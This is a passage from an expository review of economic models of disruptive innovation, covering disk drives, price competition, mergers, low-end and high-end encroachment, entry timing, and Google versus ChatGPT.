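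Whether this settles the dispute depends on the alternatives buyers had. Suppose storage cost $10 per megabyte on 5.25-inch drives and $12 on 3.5-inch drives. A 40-megabyte 3.5-inch drive would then cost $480 and an 80-megabyte 5.25-inch drive $800. A buyer who chose the 3.5-inch drive might just have wanted to save $320. But if a 40-megabyte 5.25-inch drive was also on sale for $400, the buyer who paid $480 must have preferred the smaller drive for some reason other than price or capacity. Adner's averages don't show which situation buyers faced because they combine drives of many capacities.

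The mix of drives sold was also changing. StorageNewsletter reported that Disk/Trend, an annual industry survey, forecast that sales of drives below 30 megabytes would fall in 1989 for the first time. The survey put shipments of drives between 100 and 300 megabytes at 1.8 million that year, and more than half of them were 3.5-inch models. By the end of Adner's period, the 3.5-inch drive was no longer only a cheap drive with modest capacity, so a change in its average price might reflect a change in which models people bought.

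Market prices are also weak evidence about IBM, one of the largest users of drives. According to another StorageNewsletter summary, IBM was expected to ship 1.8 million of its own 3.5-inch drives for PCs in 1988. Its decision to use them depended on its production costs and on how it wanted to design its computers, not on other firms' drive prices.

Christensen's evidence has a similar weakness. Every drive needs a motor, a casing and electronics, whatever its capacity, so drives with less capacity tend to cost more per megabyte. Part of the 20% premium may therefore be unrelated to size. His estimates for each cubic inch avoid this problem if they properly account for capacity. Even then, part of the premium may reflect the cost of making small drives, as with Berndt and colleagues' estimates for computers.

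In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) separated the effects of price, capacity and size more directly. He used Disk/Trend data from 1981 to 1998 on sales of 5.25-inch and 3.5-inch drives for desktop computers. In his demand model, a buyer's utility falls by 3.28 for each extra $1,000 in price, and is 0.91 higher for a 3.5-inch drive than for a 5.25-inch drive with the same price and capacity. A buyer in the model would therefore pay about $277 more for the smaller format (0.91 / 3.28 × $1,000).

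Capacity enters the model as a logarithm with a coefficient of 1.20, so a doubling of capacity was worth about $254. The average buyer would have accepted a 3.5-inch drive with half the capacity at the same price. This supports Christensen, because a buyer who cared only about price and capacity would have demanded a discount. But the estimate is imprecise, and when Igami pooled all regions and types of buyer, the format's effect was similar in size but no longer statistically significant.

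Timing is a bigger problem for Christensen's case. The $277 is an average over 18 years, most of them after desktop makers had begun to switch. Igami also estimated how much of each format's popularity in each year his other variables did not explain. The 3.5-inch drive overtook its rival on this measure only in 1992. Buyers may have come to prefer the smaller drive partly because computer makers had already adopted it as the standard. If so, this later preference cannot fully explain why the computer makers adopted it.

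On balance, the evidence is against an explanation based on price alone. Christensen's estimate for 1986 and Igami's for the whole period both suggest that buyers would pay extra for the smaller format. But Adner is right that buyers who paid more per megabyte may still have cared about price. Igami's estimates imply that a buyer who saved $300 by choosing a smaller drive would have valued the saving slightly more than the smaller format, so a desktop maker could easily have chosen the drive for both reasons.

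The two explanations also have more in common than the dispute suggests. In Adner's formula, a customer with fixed weights will give up more capacity for an extra unit of compactness as capacity grows. Suppose the weight on capacity is 0.9 and a drive has 40 units of capacity and 4 of compactness. The customer would give up about 1.1 units of capacity for one more unit of compactness, and about 4.4 if capacity rose to 160 units. Someone watching the market could conclude that buyers' priorities had changed when only the products had. However, fixed weights do not explain a 79-fold drop in the premium for smallness within three years. Either buyers must have had nearly all the smallness they wanted, or their computers must have changed.

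Christensen's other cases do not all support the same explanation. He reports that once hydraulic excavators could move enough earth, building contractors switched to them because they were more reliable, even though cable-operated machines could move more. Price mattered more in sheet steel. In 1989, the American minimill company Nucor opened a plant using a new casting process that was expected to cut total costs by at least 20% but left surface blemishes. Its first customers made products such as construction decking and drainage pipes, and cared more about price than appearance. Christensen expects price to become decisive only after customers have enough functionality, reliability and convenience. Adner's model allows price to matter as soon as the cheaper product is acceptable, as it did for Nucor's first customers.

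Later writers on disk drives have also treated the smaller drive as a threat from the low end of the market. The business school case *Seagate–Quantum* calls this pattern low-end encroachment and relates it to reservation prices, another term for willingness to pay.

### Why notebooks did not quickly replace desktops

Adner uses notebook computers as a counterexample to Christensen's explanation. Notebooks were smaller than desktops and had become powerful enough for many ordinary tasks. If buyers who are satisfied with performance start to choose by size, desktop owners should have switched to notebooks, just as desktop makers had switched to smaller drives. Most did not, because notebooks cost considerably more. In Berndt and colleagues' averages for 1998, portable computers cost more than twice as much as desktops, even though they were slower.

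This shows that sufficient performance and an attractive second feature do not guarantee disruption, but it does not clearly refute Christensen's theory. People who worked at one desk may have had little use for portability, and some may still have wanted the desktop's higher speed. In either case, his theory would not have predicted a switch. The comparison with disk drives is also uneven, because computer makers paid a premium for a small component that improved a product they were selling, while a household choosing a notebook had to pay the premium on the entire computer.

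Notebooks did not outsell desktops until around 2008, after the price gap had narrowed considerably. The delay fits Adner's emphasis on price. But wireless internet access had also spread by then and made portable computers more useful, so price was not the only factor.

### Fixed tastes and short-sighted firms

The example of wireless access shows a limitation of the model, which assumes that customers' weights and thresholds stay the same. If segment A's thresholds rise, as computer buyers' did with Windows 95, firm B's product may become unacceptable to that segment again. If a new use makes compactness more important to segment A, the invasion may happen sooner. A change in weights also changes overlap and symmetry, so measurements taken when a technology is new may be out of date by the time it threatens the main market.

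The firms' short-sightedness matters for the retreat upmarket because firm A does not consider where firm B's product will be in 20 periods. It therefore cannot cut costs early to discourage an invasion that has not begun, or accept lower profits now to protect its position later. A firm that looked further ahead might defend the bottom of its market. Igami found that drive makers had strong reasons to introduce the new format before their rivals, which suggests that they were less short-sighted than Adner's firms. The simulation shows that disruption can happen when firms respond sensibly to the next period, but it does not establish that firms with better foresight would also be disrupted.

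Customers in the model also switch at no cost. A desktop maker that adopted a smaller drive had to redesign its computer to gain the full benefit, and might have waited until its next computer to do so. Such switching costs delay the entrant's first sales and require a larger discount than the formula implies. After the redesign, they protect the entrant, because a computer built around a 3.5-inch drive may have no room for a 5.25-inch one. The 60% share that Christensen reports for 1989 may therefore include buyers who could no longer choose freely between the two sizes.

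Finally, Adner gives the two segments the same number of customers. This favors the entrant, whose home market is often much smaller than the one it enters, because a small market may not bring in enough money for the improvements that make a product acceptable elsewhere. However, an entrant with few customers at home has less to lose by designing and pricing its product for the larger market. *Disruptive Technologies and the Emergence of Competition* (Adner and Zemsky, 2005) examines how the relative size of the segments and firms' pricing affect the threat of disruption.

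## Price competition between old and new technologies

An entrant that cuts its price to attract mainstream customers earns less from the niche customers who were paying more. How much less it would earn from them can determine when it leaves the niche. Adner and Zemsky model two technologies in a market with distinct customer segments. They find that the threat of disruption depends on how fast the technologies advance, how many firms use each one, how large the segments are, what each unit costs to make, and whether firms can charge different customers different prices.

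### What the entrant gives up by leaving its niche

A small illustration with invented numbers, much simpler than their model, shows why each of these factors matters. An entrant with no costs sells to 100 niche buyers, who will each pay $100. Another 300 mainstream buyers would take its product at a lower price, but the entrant has to charge everyone the same. It earns $10,000 by staying in the niche. If mainstream buyers will pay at most *w*, it earns 400 × *w* by serving everyone. Leaving the niche therefore pays when

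400 × *w* > $10,000, which means *w* > $25.

If mainstream buyers would pay $20, the entrant leaves them alone, even though they find its product acceptable and supplying them costs nothing. With *n* niche buyers who will pay *V*, *m* mainstream buyers and a unit cost of *c*, the condition becomes

*w* > *c* + (*V* − *c*) × *n*/(*n* + *m*).

| Change to the example | Mainstream buyers must pay more than |
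|---|---|
| No change | $25 |
| 100 mainstream buyers instead of 300 | $50 |
| 300 niche buyers instead of 100 | $50 |
| Niche buyers will pay $120 | $30 |
| Each unit costs $20 to make | $40 |
| Separate prices for the two segments | almost nothing |

A thriving niche can therefore hold a technology back. If the niche grows, or its customers become willing to pay more, the entrant loses more by cutting its price.

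This also means that faster progress doesn't always bring disruption closer. Suppose each year's improvements add $10 to what niche buyers will pay. The amount that mainstream buyers must be willing to pay before the entrant leaves the niche then rises by $2.50 a year. If the same improvements add only $2 a year to what mainstream buyers will pay, the entrant never leaves. Adner's preference overlap therefore matters for a second reason, because mainstream customers have to value the entrant's progress enough to offset the niche's growing value.

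Separate prices remove the sacrifice, but they are hard to maintain if niche buyers can also buy the cheaper version. Suppose the entrant makes a basic version for the mainstream, and niche buyers value it at $60. If it sells for $15, a niche buyer would gain $45 from it, so the entrant can charge at most $55 for the full version. The entrant then earns $5,500 from the niche and $4,500 from the mainstream, the same $10,000 total as before. Offering two versions therefore lowers the critical figure from $25 to $15, but not to zero.

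### How far the incumbent can cut its price

So far, *w* has stood for what mainstream buyers would pay given their alternatives. Their main alternative is the incumbent's product. Suppose they value it at $120 and it costs $60 to make. If the incumbent charges the full $120, its customers gain nothing by buying from it, so they would pay up to the full value they place on the entrant's product. The entrant leaves its niche once that value exceeds $25.

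The incumbent can keep the entrant out of the mainstream market by charging less. If mainstream buyers value the incumbent's product at $120 and the entrant's at $50, they gain $25 by buying from the incumbent at $95. They would then pay the entrant no more than $25, so the entrant has no reason to leave its niche. If they value the entrant's product at $70, the incumbent must cut its price to $75 to keep the entrant out. Mainstream customers therefore benefit from the new technology through lower prices before any of them buys it.

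When mainstream buyers value the entrant's product at $85, the incumbent has to cut its price to its cost of $60 to keep them. If they value it at more than $85, the incumbent can't keep them without selling at a loss, and the entrant takes the market with a product that these buyers consider $35 worse. If the incumbent's product also cost nothing to make, the entrant would need a product worth $145 to them, which is more than the incumbent's is worth. When all mainstream buyers are alike and the incumbent will cut its price as far as its costs allow, an inferior product can win only if it is cheaper to make.

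Adner and Zemsky find that a shift from isolation to disruption lowers prices and increases social welfare, the total of buyers' gains and firms' profits. In the example, welfare rises even though mainstream buyers switch to a worse product, because the entrant's product is worth $35 less to each of them but costs $60 less to make. Each switch therefore adds $25 to the total. With the incumbent selling at cost, the 300 switches add $7,500. At the moment of disruption, this gain goes to the niche buyers, whose price falls from $100 to $25.

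Disruption also changes which improvements are worth making. While the entrant stays in its niche, an improvement worth $1 to each niche buyer earns it $100, and one that only mainstream buyers value earns it nothing. After it leaves the niche, its price depends on the mainstream, so an improvement worth $1 to each mainstream buyer earns it $400, and one that only niche buyers value earns it nothing. An entrant that considers only current profits will therefore approach the mainstream market by accident, through improvements made for niche customers that mainstream buyers also value.

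### Several firms with the same technology

The firms in Adner and Zemsky's model engage in Cournot competition. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles at the level that sells the total, so the number of firms matters.

If two entrants share the 100 niche buyers equally, each earns $5,000. If one of them then produces 300 more units, the price falls for both, but the lower price reduces the expanding firm's earnings on only 50 niche customers. Expansion pays when 350 × *w* is more than $5,000, or when *w* is above about $14. This threshold falls to $10 with three entrants and just under $8 with four. Isolation therefore becomes less stable as more firms use the new technology. More firms using the old technology have the opposite effect, because competition among them keeps the mainstream price low and leaves an entrant less to gain from expanding into that market.

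A single entrant can always stay in its niche, so it expands only if it expects to earn more, but two entrants may both end up worse off by expanding. If mainstream buyers will pay $20, the first to expand earns $7,000 instead of $5,000. If both expand, they sell 400 units in total at $20 and earn $4,000 each. This is one way to get Adner and Zemsky's result that disruption can raise or lower the profits of firms using the new technology.

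The same temptation means that high-end firms can benefit from low-end rivals. *The Existence of Low End Firms May Help High End Firms* (Ishibashi and Matsushima, 2009) studies a market where some customers want only name brands and others hardly care about quality. Price-sensitive customers intensify competition among the high-end firms, which are tempted to produce more to reach them. In the example, if low-end firms supplied the 300 mainstream buyers at $10, a high-end firm would earn only $3,500 by expanding, so both high-end firms would keep their output low and earn $5,000 each. An incumbent may therefore gain from giving up the customers who pay least, as long as the low-end firms don't improve enough to attract the rest.

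### Mergers that start or stop disruption

In ordinary Cournot models, most mergers reduce the combined profit of the merging firms. Suppose four identical firms with no costs face a straight demand line that starts at a price of 100 and falls by 1 for each unit sold. Each firm earns 400. If two of them merge, each of the three remaining firms earns 625, so the merged firm earns less than the 800 its two parts earned before. Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds established the general result in 1983. Without cost savings, such mergers usually reduce welfare, and they profit the merging firms only in markets that are already highly concentrated. Adner and Zemsky show that neither conclusion need hold when a merger can change which technologies compete with each other.

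Suppose four firms use the new technology and mainstream buyers will pay $9 for it. In the earlier example, four firms leave the niche whenever mainstream buyers will pay more than $7.69, so here they sell to everyone and earn $900 each. If two of them merge, the three remaining firms can return to the niche, because no firm would gain by leaving it on its own when mainstream buyers will pay less than $10. If they do return, each earns $3,333. The merging firms' combined profit rises from $1,800 to $3,333, even though the market was not very concentrated before the merger, and mainstream buyers can no longer buy the new technology.

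A merger between old-technology firms can have the opposite effect and trigger disruption. Suppose two such firms sell to 300 mainstream buyers, whose valuations of the product are spread evenly from $0 to $100. Four new-technology firms share 36 niche buyers, who will pay $100 each. Every mainstream buyer values the new product $5 less than the old one, and no firm has any costs. Before the merger, each new-technology firm earns $900 in the niche and would earn at most about $736 by expanding into the mainstream. The merged firm would like to raise the price to $50, but a new-technology firm could then earn $1,728 by expanding, so the two technologies would no longer stay isolated.

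| | Before the merger | Merger without disruption | Merger with disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the old product | $33 | $50 | $22 |
| Price of the new product | $100 | $100 | $17 |
| Mainstream buyers served | 200 | 150 | 234 |
| Total profit, old technology | $6,667 | $7,500 | $1,452 |
| Total profit, new technology | $3,600 | $3,600 | $3,468 |
| Social welfare | $16,933 | $14,850 | $17,034 |

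The merger to monopoly is normally the most profitable kind, but here it reduces the merging firms' profit by more than three quarters. It also increases welfare slightly, but only because mainstream buyers consider the new product just $5 worse than the old one. If they considered it $10 worse, the same merger would trigger disruption and reduce welfare.

The example also shows why Adner and Zemsky connect their model to antitrust disputes about market definition. Before the merger, sales records would show two separate markets, with different buyers and very different prices. An authority that relied on those records would predict that the merger would raise the price from $33 to $50. It could predict the fall to $22 only if it knew what mainstream buyers think of a product they have never bought, and whether its makers could expand. A merging firm has an incentive to exaggerate both the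 product's appeal to those buyers and its makers' ability to expand.

### Low-end and high-end encroachment

In models with discrete customer segments, a technology arrives in the mainstream suddenly. A second family of models, developed by Glen Schmidt and several co-authors, treats customers as a continuous range. Porteus and Schmidt (2000) study two substitute products and customers who buy at most one of them. For each product, a line shows customers' reservation prices, the most they are willing to pay. In low-end encroachment, a new product first attracts customers with low reservation prices. In high-end encroachment, it first attracts those with the highest.

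The slopes of the lines determine which happens. Suppose there are 100 customers, ranked from highest to lowest by how much they will pay for the incumbent's product. The customer at position *x* will pay 100 − *x* dollars, so the first will pay about $100 and the last almost nothing. Each unit costs the incumbent $20. Without competition, the incumbent charges $60, sells to the first 40 customers and makes $1,600.

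A low-end entrant now offers a product that costs $10 to make and is worth 60 − *x*/2 to customer *x*. The incumbent's product is worth $40 more than the entrant's to the first customer, $20 more to the customer at position 40, and the same to the customer at position 80. Because the entrant's line is flatter, the incumbent's advantage shrinks along the ranking, and the least eager customers are the first to prefer the cheaper product. A high-end entrant's line is steeper. If its product is worth 160 − 2*x*, the first customer values it at $60 more than the incumbent's and the customer at position 60 values the two equally, so the most eager customers switch first.

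Each firm chooses its best price given the other's. Against the low-end entrant, the incumbent's best price is $30 plus half the entrant's price. The entrant's best price is $10 plus a quarter of the incumbent's. Both conditions hold when the incumbent charges $40 and the entrant charges $20. The same calculation for a high-end entrant with a unit cost of $60 gives the second column.

| | Low-end entrant | High-end entrant |
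|---|---|---|
| Entrant's price | $20 | $80 |
| Entrant's customers | 40 to 80 | 0 to 20 |
| Entrant's profit | $400 | $400 |
| Incumbent's price | $40 | $40 |
| Incumbent's customers | 0 to 40 | 20 to 60 |
| Incumbent's profit | $800 | $800 |

The incumbent would record 40 sales at $40 each in both cases. It could tell only from its customer list that one entrant had taken its best customers and the other had taken none.

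Porteus and Schmidt suggest that low-end encroachment may help explain why incumbents sometimes fail to recognise a threat, citing disk drives as an example. The numerical example only partly supports this. The incumbent keeps its original 40 customers, but only by cutting its price by a third. If it had kept charging $60, the entrant would have charged $25 and left it with 10 customers, a loss the incumbent could hardly overlook.

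The threat is easier to miss when the people who care least about the old product like the new one most. Suppose the new product is worth 20 + *x*/2 to customer *x*. If it costs $20 to make, the entrant's most profitable price is $45, and it sells to customers 50 to 100. The incumbent still charges $60 and sells to customers 0 to 40, and the ten customers in between buy nothing. The incumbent's sales, price and profit stay the same, as in Adner and Zemsky's isolation. The two groups of customers meet when the new product's unit cost falls to $10, and further progress then brings the firms into competition.

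### Cheaper production and better products

An entrant can advance by improving its product or by making it more cheaply. Porteus and Schmidt combine the two in a single measure, the degree of product/process innovation, which determines the effect on sales, prices and profits. In the low-end example, an improvement worth $7 to every customer has the same effect as a $7 cut in unit cost. Either way, the entrant's sales rise from 40 to 52, its profit rises to $676, and it takes 4 of the incumbent's 40 customers. If the improvement is worth $14, the entrant sells 64 units, twice the incumbent's 32, even though the first 52 customers in the ranking still think the entrant's product is worse.

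In *Changes in product attributes and costs as drivers of new product diffusion*, Schmidt and Druehl (2005) turn this into a theory of how new products spread. They describe a product by its depth, which is the highest reservation price minus the unit cost, and its breadth, which is greater when reservation prices fall more slowly from one customer to the next (a flatter line). In the example, the incumbent's depth is $80, and the low-end entrant's grows from $50 to $64.

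Most diffusion theories assume that people adopt a product after hearing about it from advertising or from other users. In Schmidt and Druehl's model, customers can be fully informed about the products from the start and still switch at different times, because the products' depth and breadth change. They fitted the model to data on disk drives and microprocessors. A good fit does not rule out the older explanation, since both kinds of model can produce sales that rise slowly, then quickly, then level off.

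The lines also show that the new product is worth more to an outsider than to the incumbent. Porteus and Schmidt work out the case of a monopolist selling both products. In the example, such a firm would keep the old product at $60, charge $35 for the new one, and make $1,700. An incumbent that already makes $1,600 therefore gains only $100 by introducing the low-end product itself, while an outsider gains $400. The difference is due to cannibalisation and arises without any mistake by the incumbent.

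Once the outsider has entered, the incumbent has a reason to buy it. The incumbent makes $800 in competition and would make $1,700 if it owned both products, so it could pay up to $900 for an entrant that earns $400 on its own. Customers would lose from the purchase, because only 50 would buy anything, compared with 80 under competition. *Disruptive Innovation and Antitrust* (Larouche and de Streel, 2023) considers such acquisitions a problem for merger control, including "killer acquisitions" and purchases meant to deny a potential disruptor a foothold or to copy what it offers. In the example, the incumbent could protect the old product without withdrawing the new one, by raising the new one's price from $20 to $35.

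### Six ways into a market

Later work by Schmidt and his co-authors divides each kind of encroachment into three types. *Sneaky Disruption High and Low* (Anderson, 2008) gives examples of the low-end types. Discount retailers took customers from department stores immediately. The iPod opened a fringe market before moving into the mainstream market for music on CDs. Mobile phones started in a detached market, where customers had a very different need from those of the established product, and later competed with landlines. *A strategy for opening a new market* (Druehl and Schmidt, 2008) analyses the detached case in detail.

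"Low-end" can be a misleading name for such products, because it refers to how little customers value the old product and has little to do with their income or the price of the new one. Early mobile phones were expensive, and people bought them for something a landline could not provide. The encroachment was still low-end, because the landline customers who valued the landline least were the first to give it up.

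van der Rhee, Schmidt and Van Orden (2012), in *High-end Encroachment Patterns of New Products*, distinguish high-end products that compete immediately, those that add a new attribute, and those that open a new market. A product of the last type may spread slowly or rapidly, remain in its niche on purpose, or turn out to be a fad. Their two case studies are the iPhone and Tesla's electric cars. Apple cut the iPhone's price by a third only 68 days after launch. In terms of the earlier example, a firm that sells to eager customers first and cuts its price afterwards is charging separate prices, so it can reach the mainstream without giving up what the niche will pay. The method works less well if eager customers learn to wait.

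Tesla's problem was its high costs. Van der Rhee and his co-authors argued that it had to use revenue from wealthy buyers to reduce costs fast enough to lower prices, which would increase sales and reduce costs further. A high-end entrant without this cycle stays in its niche, however good its product is.

To predict which path a product will take, MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Position Your Innovation in the Marketplace* recommends asking whether its basic functions are better or worse than those of existing products, and how groundbreaking its new attributes are. Answering these questions is easier than asking for each customer's reservation price, but they leave out production costs. In the numerical example, the high-end entrant's product is worth up to $160 and costs $60 to make. If it cost $130 to make, nobody would buy it, because even the most eager customer would gain at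 most $30 from it, compared with $40 from the incumbent's product at its original price of $60.

Only low-end encroachment can be disruption in the narrow sense. The teaching case *Case Article—Seagate–Quantum* makes this point by contrasting a smaller disk drive with the Pentium IV processor, which sold first to the most demanding customers.

### Sudden and gradual displacement

In both approaches, a product can take customers who think it is worse, and lower production costs help it do so. But their examples differ in whether the entrant's price falls or rises as it gains customers. In the example based on discrete segments, the entrant's price falls from $100 to $25 when it leaves the niche, and its sales jump from 100 to 400. In the low-end example with continuous lines, the entrant's price rises from $20 to $26 as its product improves by $14, and its sales grow from 40 to 64. An incumbent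 that expects a sudden price cut could therefore overlook a rival that is slowly raising its prices and taking customers.

The difference comes from whether the entrant starts with a niche of customers who pay far more than the rest. The low-end entrant has no such niche, so it gives up little by selling to more people. Adner and Zemsky's entrant does, which is why segment sizes and separate prices matter so much in their model. Which approach fits a market better depends on whether the first customers wanted something special or just something cheap. The 3.5-inch disk drive fits Adner and Zemsky's model if portable computer makers paid a high price for its small size, while a minimill's reinforcing bar fits the low-end approach.

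The approaches also assume different kinds of competition. In Adner and Zemsky's model, firms choose quantities, which usually leaves prices above cost, so a slightly worse product can find buyers without being cheaper to make. Firms that set prices compete harder for the same customers. Porteus and Schmidt's model also has only one or two firms, so it cannot show how several firms using the same technology hurt each other, or what happens when two of them merge.

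In the examples for both approaches, firms set prices for products whose quality is already fixed. *Competing for Low-End Markets* finds that when firms also choose quality, growth in the number of customers with low valuations can instead weaken price competition and raise profits, up to a certain size, because firms make their products less alike. A pioneer may choose the lower quality and earn more than the firm that follows it. An experiment supported some of these predictions. In such a market, the incumbent might already sell the lower-quality product with which a disruptive entrant would normally start.

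## When entrants enter and incumbents respond

Adner and Zemsky ask whether a new technology will leave its niche, but the firms in their model do not choose when to launch or copy it. In *Disruptive Timing* (Management Science, 2025), Chu, Li and colleagues let firms make both choices. An incumbent sells the existing technology, and an entrant can arrive with a new one at any moment. The incumbent then decides whether and when to switch. Each firm correctly anticipates the other's response.

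### Progress, learning and costs

Technologies in the model improve in two ways. Some progress comes from outside the firm, as when chips get cheaper, and helps everyone who uses the technology. The rest is learning, which a firm gains only by using the technology. An incumbent that switches gives up what it has learned about the old technology and starts learning about the new one later than the entrant did. The entrant pays a fixed cost to enter, and the incumbent pays one to switch.

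Demand follows a logit model, which economists often use to describe choices between products. A customer's willingness to pay for a product is its general value plus a random amount for personal taste. If the incumbent's product is ahead by *D* in general value, the entrant's market share is

1 / (1 + *e*^(*D*/*β*)).

*β* measures how much customers differ. If the incumbent leads by 2, the entrant gets 12% of the market when *β* is 1 and 27% when *β* is 2. Each firm's profit is a fixed fraction of its added value, which is the value the market would lose if the firm left.

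### When to wait and when to hurry

By choosing when to enter, the entrant also chooses how far ahead the incumbent will be on that day. Suppose outside progress improves the new technology by *m* more per year than the old one, and the incumbent's learning adds *L* per year to the old one. If the entrant waits *T* years, the incumbent's lead at entry is

initial lead + (*L* − *m*) × *T*.

Relative progress is slow when *m* is less than *L*. The incumbent's lead then grows while the entrant waits, which makes keeping the old technology more profitable. Waiting does not make switching on the day of entry more profitable, because the two firms would have equally good products and split the market evenly whenever entry occurred. After a long enough wait, the incumbent therefore prefers to keep the old technology, and an entrant that learns fast enough can then overtake it.

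Relative progress is fast when *m* is greater than *L*. The new technology then matures without the entrant's help, and an incumbent facing a late entrant can adopt it immediately. So the entrant does better by entering early, while the new technology is still poor and the old one still earns the incumbent a lot. The entrant learns for as long as the incumbent delays, and the incumbent never catches up. If the entrant gets far enough ahead, switching is no longer worth the cost to the incumbent.

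Chu and colleagues consider moderately slow outside progress more dangerous to an incumbent than very fast progress, because the old product stays ahead long enough to make switching unattractive. If progress is very fast, the incumbent can adopt the improved technology later.

### Three runs with different switching costs

Three of the published runs differ only in the incumbent's switching cost. The old technology starts 0.2 ahead and gains another 0.3 per unit of time from outside progress. The incumbent has nothing more to learn about the old technology, while the entrant's learning adds 1.7 per unit of time to the new one. Entry costs 0.5, and *β* is 1. The shares and profits below follow from the model's formulas. Profits are discounted to the start, with the entry cost deducted.

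| Cost of switching | Entrant enters | Incumbent switches | Entrant's market share | Entrant's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | At once | Never | 45%, rising towards 100% | 8.3 |
| 1.0 | At time 1.21 | Never | 36%, rising towards 100% | 4.6 |
| 0.2 | At once | At once | 50% throughout | 1.2 |

If both firms adopt the new technology at the start, the incumbent's future profits are worth 1.73 before subtracting the cost of switching. If the entrant enters at the start and the incumbent keeps the old technology, those profits are worth about 0.52. The incumbent therefore switches in response to immediate entry if switching costs less than about 1.2.

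When switching costs the incumbent 1.5, it will not switch regardless of when the entrant comes, so the entrant has no reason to wait. At a cost of 1.0, the incumbent would switch if the entrant came immediately, so the entrant waits until the old technology's lead has grown enough to make staying as attractive as switching. The incumbent then loses, although it would have survived immediate entry. At 0.2, the entrant would have to wait about four times as long as at 1.0 to prevent a switch, and it prefers to enter immediately and take half the market.

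The firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.4 per unit of time. If a real firm discounted at 10% a year, one unit would equal four years, and the entrant in the second run would wait almost five years.

### The other outcomes

Chu and colleagues call these three outcomes perfect, postponed and partial disruption. Two others, passing and phased disruption, require fast relative progress. In passing disruption, the entrant enters at once, and the incumbent loses much of the market before it switches and wins a little back. Phased disruption is the same, except that the entrant first waits until the technology is mature enough to justify the cost of entry. In both cases, market shares stay constant after the incumbent switches, and the entrant has the larger share because it started learning first.

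The last outcome, pretend disruption, looks like a successful attack at first, because the entrant wins customers on arrival and the incumbent never responds. In the published run, the entrant starts with 23% of the market. Outside progress favours the old technology by 1.9 per unit of time, and the entrant's learning offsets only 1.8 of that, so the entrant's share drops to about 10% after ten units of time and keeps falling towards zero. Entering is still worthwhile, because the early profits more than cover the entry cost of 0.2.

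Observers cannot easily tell which outcome a market is heading for. Chu and colleagues suggest Cloudflare as an example of postponed disruption, but concede that nobody can infer whether it delayed its entry on purpose. Cloudflare, which delivers web content using ordinary computers and its own software, entered more than ten years after that approach became well known. By then, its rival Akamai was committed to a network of specialised hardware. Partial disruption is easier to recognise. When Robinhood offered share trading without commission, Charles Schwab and other brokers dropped their commissions too, and both the entrant and the incumbents survived.

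### What customers contribute to the timing

Greater variety among customers slows the shift between technologies. In the runs where the incumbent never switches, the entrant gains 1.4 on it per unit of time. At that rate, the entrant goes from 10% to 90% of the market in 3.1 units of time if *β* is 1 and 6.3 if *β* is 2. When progress is slow, greater variety also lengthens the wait needed to prevent the incumbent from switching. Variety softens competition, so the incumbent earns more from sharing the market, and switching remains worthwhile for longer.

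This variety in taste is simpler than in Adner's 2002 model. Personal taste is random and unrelated to a product's features, so this model has no niche whose priorities might overlap with the mainstream's. It also has no functional threshold, and even a very poor product finds a few buyers immediately.

The advice to wait under slow progress depends on the assumption that willingness to pay rises by the same amount with each unit of performance, so customers never become saturated. Waiting works because customers will pay for the incumbent's growing lead, which makes the old technology more profitable to keep. If customers were like the shopkeeper, who pays almost nothing for extra performance, a bigger lead would hardly raise the incumbent's profits, and the entrant would gain much less by waiting.

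The model also uses a broader idea of disruption. An entrant wins more than half of the customers only when its product has the higher general value. Winning this majority counts as disruption in the narrow sense only if the product is still worse on the main measure of performance but makes up for it in some other way.

### Google and ChatGPT

Chu and colleagues suggest that the contest between Google and ChatGPT may be a passing disruption. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, and it gained more than 100 million users in two months. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind such chatbots, in 2017 but had not rebuilt its search engine around it. Chu and colleagues say this delay was arguably rational, because chatbots were expensive to run and an immediate switch would have cost Google tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars in profit. They thought it too soon to call Google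 a victim of perfect disruption.

Google has since begun to switch. *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?* (Battelle, 2026) reported in September that the company had built AI Mode, its conversational search, into its main search service less than four months earlier, and that more than a billion people had started using it. Haynes's account of *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* describes AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional search as becoming a single product. But the switch is far from complete. AI Mode accounted for only 6.8% of searches in October data from the analytics firm Similarweb, cited in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026).

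Passing disruption predicts a delayed switch, but other parts of the pattern are missing. Google should have lost much of its market before switching. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, reported in November that OpenAI's Adam Fry said ChatGPT receives about one-fifth as many search-like queries as Google. That would be a sixth of the two services' combined total, although OpenAI has not explained the comparison, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Google's queries are also growing at their fastest rate in five years, and its revenue from search and related advertising rose 12% to $63.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*.

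OpenAI's head start has also not given it the stable majority that the basic model predicts. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that users were increasingly choosing Google's Gemini chatbot. Chatbots are a different market from search, but they are where OpenAI's early learning should have helped it most.

One of the model's extensions fits Google's case better than the basic model, in which an incumbent learns nothing about a technology until it switches. The extension gives the incumbent a lasting advantage from assets that remain useful after it switches. Google had worked on the underlying technology for years before changing its search engine, and it could offer AI Mode to people who already used that search engine.

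Many customers also use both firms, whereas those in the model choose one or the other. Southern (2026), in *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*, reports Similarweb's finding that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google. The logit formula could still describe individual searches, with the same person choosing Google for one question and ChatGPT for the next.

Finally, the model's incumbent pays a single fixed cost to switch, but part of Google's cost recurs. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* that search revenue growth slowed for a second consecutive quarter, partly because, according to Google, AI Mode brings in less money. This cost rises as more searches move to AI Mode and falls as Google gets better at selling advertising there, so Google has a reason to switch gradually. On the present evidence, perfect disruption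 looks unlikely, but Google has kept far more of its market than an incumbent in a passing disruption would.

### Rivals who later become partners

An incumbent can also license the new technology or buy the entrant, a response that Chu and colleagues leave to future research. Marx, Gans and Hsu (2013) model it in two periods in *Dynamic Commercialization Strategies for Disruptive Technologies*. In the first period, nobody knows whether the technology will prove valuable, and integrating it into the incumbent's products would be costly. By the second, the uncertainty is gone and integration is cheaper.

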